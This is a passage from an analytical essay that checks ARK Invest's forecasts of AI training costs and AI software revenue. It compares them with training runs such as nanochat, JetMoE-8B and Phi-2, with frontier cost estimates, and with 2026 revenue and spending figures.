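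Any one record depends partly on luck. When Karpathy repeated one of the March runs seven times with identical settings, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three were below GPT-2's 0.2565. He accepted the record because the average score was above GPT-2's.

Starting from GPT-2 also makes the savings look larger, because OpenAI trained it on a small dataset that the model probably went through many times, which later researchers learned to avoid. GPT-3 took about 7,000 times as much computing as Karpathy's January run, so the same savings may not carry over to it.

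### Matching GPT-3

Developers have little reason to train a model that only just matches GPT-3, so published models tend to be better than it, and their training costs are upper limits on the cost of matching it. One of the cheaper examples is JetMoE-8B, which Yikang Shen and colleagues released in 2024. Training took 30,000 H100-hours, or about $90,000 at $3 an hour, and the model scored 49 percent on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 44. ARK's forecast for that year is about $40,000. A weaker model that still matched GPT-3 might have come closer to that figure.

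Microsoft trained Phi-2, released in December 2023, on 96 A100s for 14 days. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that MosaicML charged that year, this would cost about $81,000, below the $135,000 that ARK's path gives for 2023. Whether Phi-2 matched GPT-3 depends on the test. It scored about 57 percent on MMLU, but on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored about 45 percent, compared with GPT-3's 71.

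Phi-2 was also trained partly on text generated by GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model. Training on a stronger model's output can save a lot of computing. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's performance with 3 percent of the computing. Anyone who can get the larger model's output can make such savings, but the calculation leaves out the cost of training the larger model. ARK did not say whether its forecast allows this method, which could change the estimated cost of matching an older model by more than tenfold.

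Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if it has seen the questions in training. Popular benchmarks are widely available online, and newer datasets contain more benchmark material, so the cost of reaching GPT-3's score can fall even when the cost of matching its ability does not. Developers also select training data partly because it raises benchmark scores. Ho thinks these effects make measured progress look somewhat too fast, but probably not by much, because newer models do handle unfamiliar tasks better.

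Comparing losses instead of test scores would avoid some of this, but losses can be compared only when measured on the same text. When nanochat's dataset changed in March, Karpathy noted that the new losses could no longer be compared with the old ones.

The $3,600 that ARK forecasts for 2026 would pay for about 1,200 H100-hours, one twenty-fifth of what JetMoE-8B used. At the speed of Karpathy's January run, those hours would provide 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one-fiftieth of the compute in MosaicML's 2022 recipe. Cutting compute that much in four years would require software efficiency to improve by a factor of 2.7 a year, near the top of the rates in the table.

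### What $30 would buy

ARK's 2030 figure of $30 is much harder to reach. At $3 an hour, that buys ten H100-hours. Karpathy needed 24 H100-hours to match GPT-2 in January 2026, and the March record still took 13.

Computing will presumably be cheaper by 2030. If its cost falls 33 percent a year, $30 will then buy what 49 H100-hours provide now, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model to train on that budget has roughly 900 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as GPT-3. For such a model to match GPT-3, the FLOP required would have to fall by a factor of about 1,250 from MosaicML's 2022 recipe, or 2.4 a year for eight years.

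That rate is not far out of line with the estimates above, but the model's small size is a problem. Ho and colleagues wrote that their trend is not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match the performance of much larger ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains shrink as the training budget shrinks. A model with 900 million parameters also has much less room to store facts, so it would most likely fall short on tests like TriviaQA, where even Phi-2, which is three times as large, was well behind.

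## Frontier spending and AI software revenue, 2022 to 2026

### What the largest training runs cost

The cost of training the largest new models rose every year, while the cost of matching an old model fell. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten most compute-intensive models at its release.

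A laboratory still has its chips when a run ends, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value that the chips lost while it lasted:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.32 reflects an assumption that chips lose about 28 percent of their value a year as better ones come out. Suppose a chip costs $10,000. Adding its share of the server and network brings the total to about $20,000. If the training run starts a year after the chip goes on sale, that value has fallen to about $14,600, and each hour of training on the chip costs about 54 cents, plus electricity.

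On this method, frontier cost has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead gives a factor of 2.5, with costs about twice as high on average. The growth rate is less certain than these similar results suggest, because Google doesn't sell its TPU chips and their prices are estimates. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the factor to about 3.

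The most expensive run in the data was GPT-4's, at $40 million. It needed hardware worth about $800 million but used up only about a twentieth of that value. Experiments and salaries add a lot to the cost of the final run. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more detail, pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost. They put the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, at $4 million, less than the $4.6 million that ARK used for the final run alone. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference between owning chips and renting them.

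If frontier training costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5 times a year, which would take GPT-4's $40 million to nearly $5 billion by the same date. The higher rate fits Epoch's other estimates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. The match is only approximate because the chip estimate starts in 2023.

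### Why spending rose as computing got cheaper

ARK attributes rising AI spending to the Jevons paradox, in which a product gets cheaper and people find so many more uses for it that they spend more on it in total. Frank Downing makes this argument in ARK Invest's *AI Infrastructure*, a talk on *Big Ideas 2026*.

Falling prices can explain only a small part of the growth in computing used for training runs. If they were the only cause, each 1 percent fall in the price of computing would have to raise the amount laboratories bought by about 4 percent, an extreme response for any product. A better explanation is that larger runs have reliably produced better models. A laboratory with a constant budget would get 1.49 times as much computing each year as the year before, while its competitors used five times as much.

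Something similar happened with the use of finished models. Downing and Soja (2026), in *AIインフラ*, the Japanese edition of the same chapter, show the price of a fixed score on an index of AI tests falling from $28.90 to $0.10 per million tokens. Over roughly the same period, usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, grew 25-fold. If every token had become 100 times cheaper, 25 times as many tokens would have cost a quarter as much. Spending rose because many customers moved to better models, and the price of the best ones stayed about the same.

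Frontier training runs probably can't keep growing this fast. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If the largest runs kept growing 5-fold a year, they would double annually relative to the supply of new chips. Labs can sustain that for a while by training longer or giving one run a larger share of their chips, but both have limits.

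### ARK's $17 billion model

*Big Ideas 2023* also forecast the cost of training a model with 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 720 times as many training tokens. ARK expected that cost to fall from $17 billion to $600,000 by 2030, or about 72 percent a year.

This forecast includes software savings, but most of them can't occur because ARK fixed the model's size and the amount of training data. Better training methods cut costs by letting a smaller model, or one trained on less data, reach the same performance. ARK assumed 57 times GPT-3's parameters and 720 times its tokens, which requires about 41,000 times as much arithmetic. The cost of that arithmetic can fall only through cheaper hardware or software that keeps the chips busier. MosaicML was already using more than 46 percent of its A100s' peak speed, so fuller use could lower the cost by a factor of about two at most.

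| Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Source of the rate | Cost in 2030, starting from $17 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | ARK's hardware forecast | $20 million |
| 33% | Measured chip prices | $700 million |
| 22% | Measured rents | $2.3 billion |

Even ARK's own hardware forecast therefore gives a cost more than 30 times its published figure.

The $17 billion starting cost also looks too low. It is close to the $18.5 billion you get by multiplying MosaicML's $450,000 by 41,000, but that $450,000 paid for a 30-billion-parameter model that needed only about a third of GPT-3's computing. At MosaicML's 2022 prices, the run ARK described, about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would have cost more than $50 billion. At October 2026 H100 rents, it would still cost about $20 billion, or perhaps half that for a company that owned its chips. ARK's forecast implies a 2026 cost of about $100 million.

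There are two more generous ways to read the forecast. ARK may have meant the cost of matching the large model's performance with a smaller one, in which case software savings do count. Or it may have meant a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so needs less arithmetic than its size suggests. But such a model usually performs worse than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

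AI labs may soon train on this scale anyway. If the computing used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year from GPT-3 onward, it will reach 41,000 times GPT-3's in early 2027, and developers will pay billions of dollars for it.

### Two routes to $14 trillion

ARK first published its $14 trillion forecast in June 2022, seven months before it raised its estimate of the annual decline in training costs to 70 percent. Summerlin (2022) estimated in *Productivity Gains Could Propel The AI Software Market To $14 Trillion* that by 2030 AI would make the average knowledge worker nearly 140 percent more productive. He valued this gain at about $50,000 per worker, or $56 trillion worldwide. He assumed that companies would pay software vendors 25 cents for each dollar of extra output, which gives $14 trillion in software revenue.

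The productivity estimate depends on how much of each job AI can do. Summerlin's figures follow the formula

output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

If AI does half of a worker's tasks, the worker has twice as much time for the rest and output doubles. If it does three-quarters, output quadruples. The gain rises steeply as AI does more of the tasks, so the result depends heavily on office and administrative support staff. They make up 35 percent of American knowledge workers in the article, and Summerlin assumed that AI could do 75 percent of their tasks. Weighted by headcount, they contribute about 105 of the 140 percentage points of average gain. If AI did half of their tasks instead, the average gain would be about 70 percent and the revenue about $7 trillion.

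Summerlin also cited a scenario from the consulting firm McKinsey in which AI automates 15 percent of labor tasks by 2030. Under the same formula, output would rise by only 18 percent and the revenue would be about $1.8 trillion. He argued that automation would go further because AI was improving quickly and companies had strong reasons to adopt it.

Another problem is that ARK valued the extra output at existing wages. An office that can process four times as many invoices may not have four times as many to process, and work usually gets cheaper as it becomes abundant.

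In January 2023, ARK reached the same $14 trillion with different inputs. It raised the productivity gain by a factor of about 2.5, to roughly $140 trillion, which is more than the entire world economy's output in 2025, and cut the vendors' share from 25 to 10 percent. It may be a coincidence that these changes cancel almost exactly, but the second calculation doesn't make the first more credible, since it replaced both inputs. ARK's full range for 2030 was $0.8 trillion to $41 trillion, a roughly 50-fold difference.

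ARK Invest's *AI Productivity*, a talk by its analyst Jozef Soja, offers some evidence on the vendors' share. It estimates that the average knowledge worker who uses ChatGPT saves about 50 minutes a day, worth $47. That is almost $1,000 over a month of 21 working days, while the subscription costs $20. If the estimate of time saved is right, OpenAI receives about 2 percent of the value, far below both 10 and 25 percent. The share may be larger for customers who pay per use or buy more expensive plans.

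Neither calculation includes the cost of training. Summerlin cited its decline of about 60 percent a year as a reason to expect rapid progress and wide adoption, but his multiplication would still have given $14 trillion if he had used 40 or 80 percent. Cheaper training could reduce vendors' revenue by letting more companies build competing models, which makes it harder for any of them to keep a large share of the value. Either the training forecast or the revenue forecast could therefore come true without the other.

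### Revenue in 2026

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That revenue would have to grow 140-fold in four years, or about 3.4-fold a year, to reach $14 trillion by mid-2030.

Other companies also sell AI software, so the market is larger than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If it were twice as large, the required growth would be 2.9 times a year. But simply adding other companies' revenue would count some money twice, because start-ups such as the coding-tool maker Cursor pay OpenAI and Anthropic for the models in their products.

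Revenue has recently grown faster than 3.4 times a year. Around the start of 2026, ARK Invest put annualized revenue at roughly $20 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic. That combined $29 billion more than tripled to $100 billion in about half a year. Anything close to that pace would be hard to sustain for four more years, because revenue would soon become large compared with what customers spend on labor. ARK expects employers to pay knowledge workers more than $45 trillion in 2030, and $14 trillion is almost a third of that.

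Although the title of the 2022 forecast refers to AI software, Summerlin's growth path began with spending on all software, which he expected to rise 42 percent a year from just under $1 trillion. At that rate, spending would reach about $2.4 trillion in 2025 and $3.4 trillion in 2026. Actual spending seems to be much lower. In the low case in *Big Ideas 2026*, ARK Invest has software spending grow 19 percent a year to $3 trillion in 2030, which implies about $1.3 trillion in 2025. Most of that spending has nothing to do with AI, so it can't be compared with the $100 billion.

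ARK did better on total IT spending. In 2022, Summerlin reported a consensus forecast of about $5 trillion in worldwide IT spending for 2030. Gartner (2026), a research firm whose figures he had used, now expects $6.37 trillion in 2026. Summerlin was right that the consensus was too low, though his own forecast of more than $20 trillion in 2030 implies over $9 trillion by 2026. He also expected software to drive the increase, but Gartner names data-center systems and rented computing infrastructure as the fastest-growing segments.

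In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that AI spending would rise 47 percent to $2.59 trillion for the year. More than 45 percent of that total is infrastructure, including chips, servers and devices. AI companies and cloud providers buy much of this infrastructure to serve their customers, whereas ARK's $14 trillion was meant to measure what those customers pay for software. Four more years of 47 percent growth would bring Gartner's total to about $12 trillion, but that would not by itself support ARK's forecast.

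### What ARK forecasts now

*Big Ideas 2026*, published in January, forecasts spending on all software. ARK Invest expects this spending to grow 19 to 56 percent a year, depending on how aggressively companies adopt AI, and to reach $3 trillion in 2030 with modest adoption or almost $7 trillion with accelerated adoption.

These totals don't cover the full range of growth rates. Reaching almost $7 trillion from about $1.3 trillion in 2025 requires growth of about 40 percent a year, near the middle of the range. Growth of 56 percent a year gives about $12 trillion. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, Cathie Wood called the upper rate the bull case and put it at 54 percent, which gives about $11 trillion. The most optimistic case is therefore not far below the old $14 trillion, but it now covers all software, including the kind that companies were buying before AI.

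Wood said that software spending had been growing by 14 percent a year. If that continued, it would reach about $2.5 trillion in 2030 anyway, so AI adds roughly $4.5 trillion a year in the $7 trillion case, less than a third of the 2023 forecast. ARK has also tied this spending more closely to wages, assuming that companies divert to software part of the growth in what they would have spent on knowledge workers, while employment of those workers still grows by more than 3 percent a year.

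ARK has changed its forecast for hardware much less. In 2022 it expected AI hardware revenue of $1.7 trillion in 2030. It now expects $1.4 trillion of spending on data-center systems (servers, networking and storage), up from about $500 billion in 2025. ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030* reports a slightly higher figure. ARK's cut is somewhat larger than the totals suggest, because data-center systems include equipment unrelated to AI. The $1.4 trillion excludes buildings and power supply, so the full cost of the data centers would be higher.

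Downing and Soja label the chart with growth of 30 percent a year, but that rate seems to cover 2023 to 2030 and so includes the boom that has already happened. Tripling to $1.4 trillion from 2025 requires growth of only about 23 percent a year. That is slower than the 29 percent ARK Invest gives for the years since ChatGPT's launch, so this forecast, unlike the one for software, does not depend on growth speeding up.
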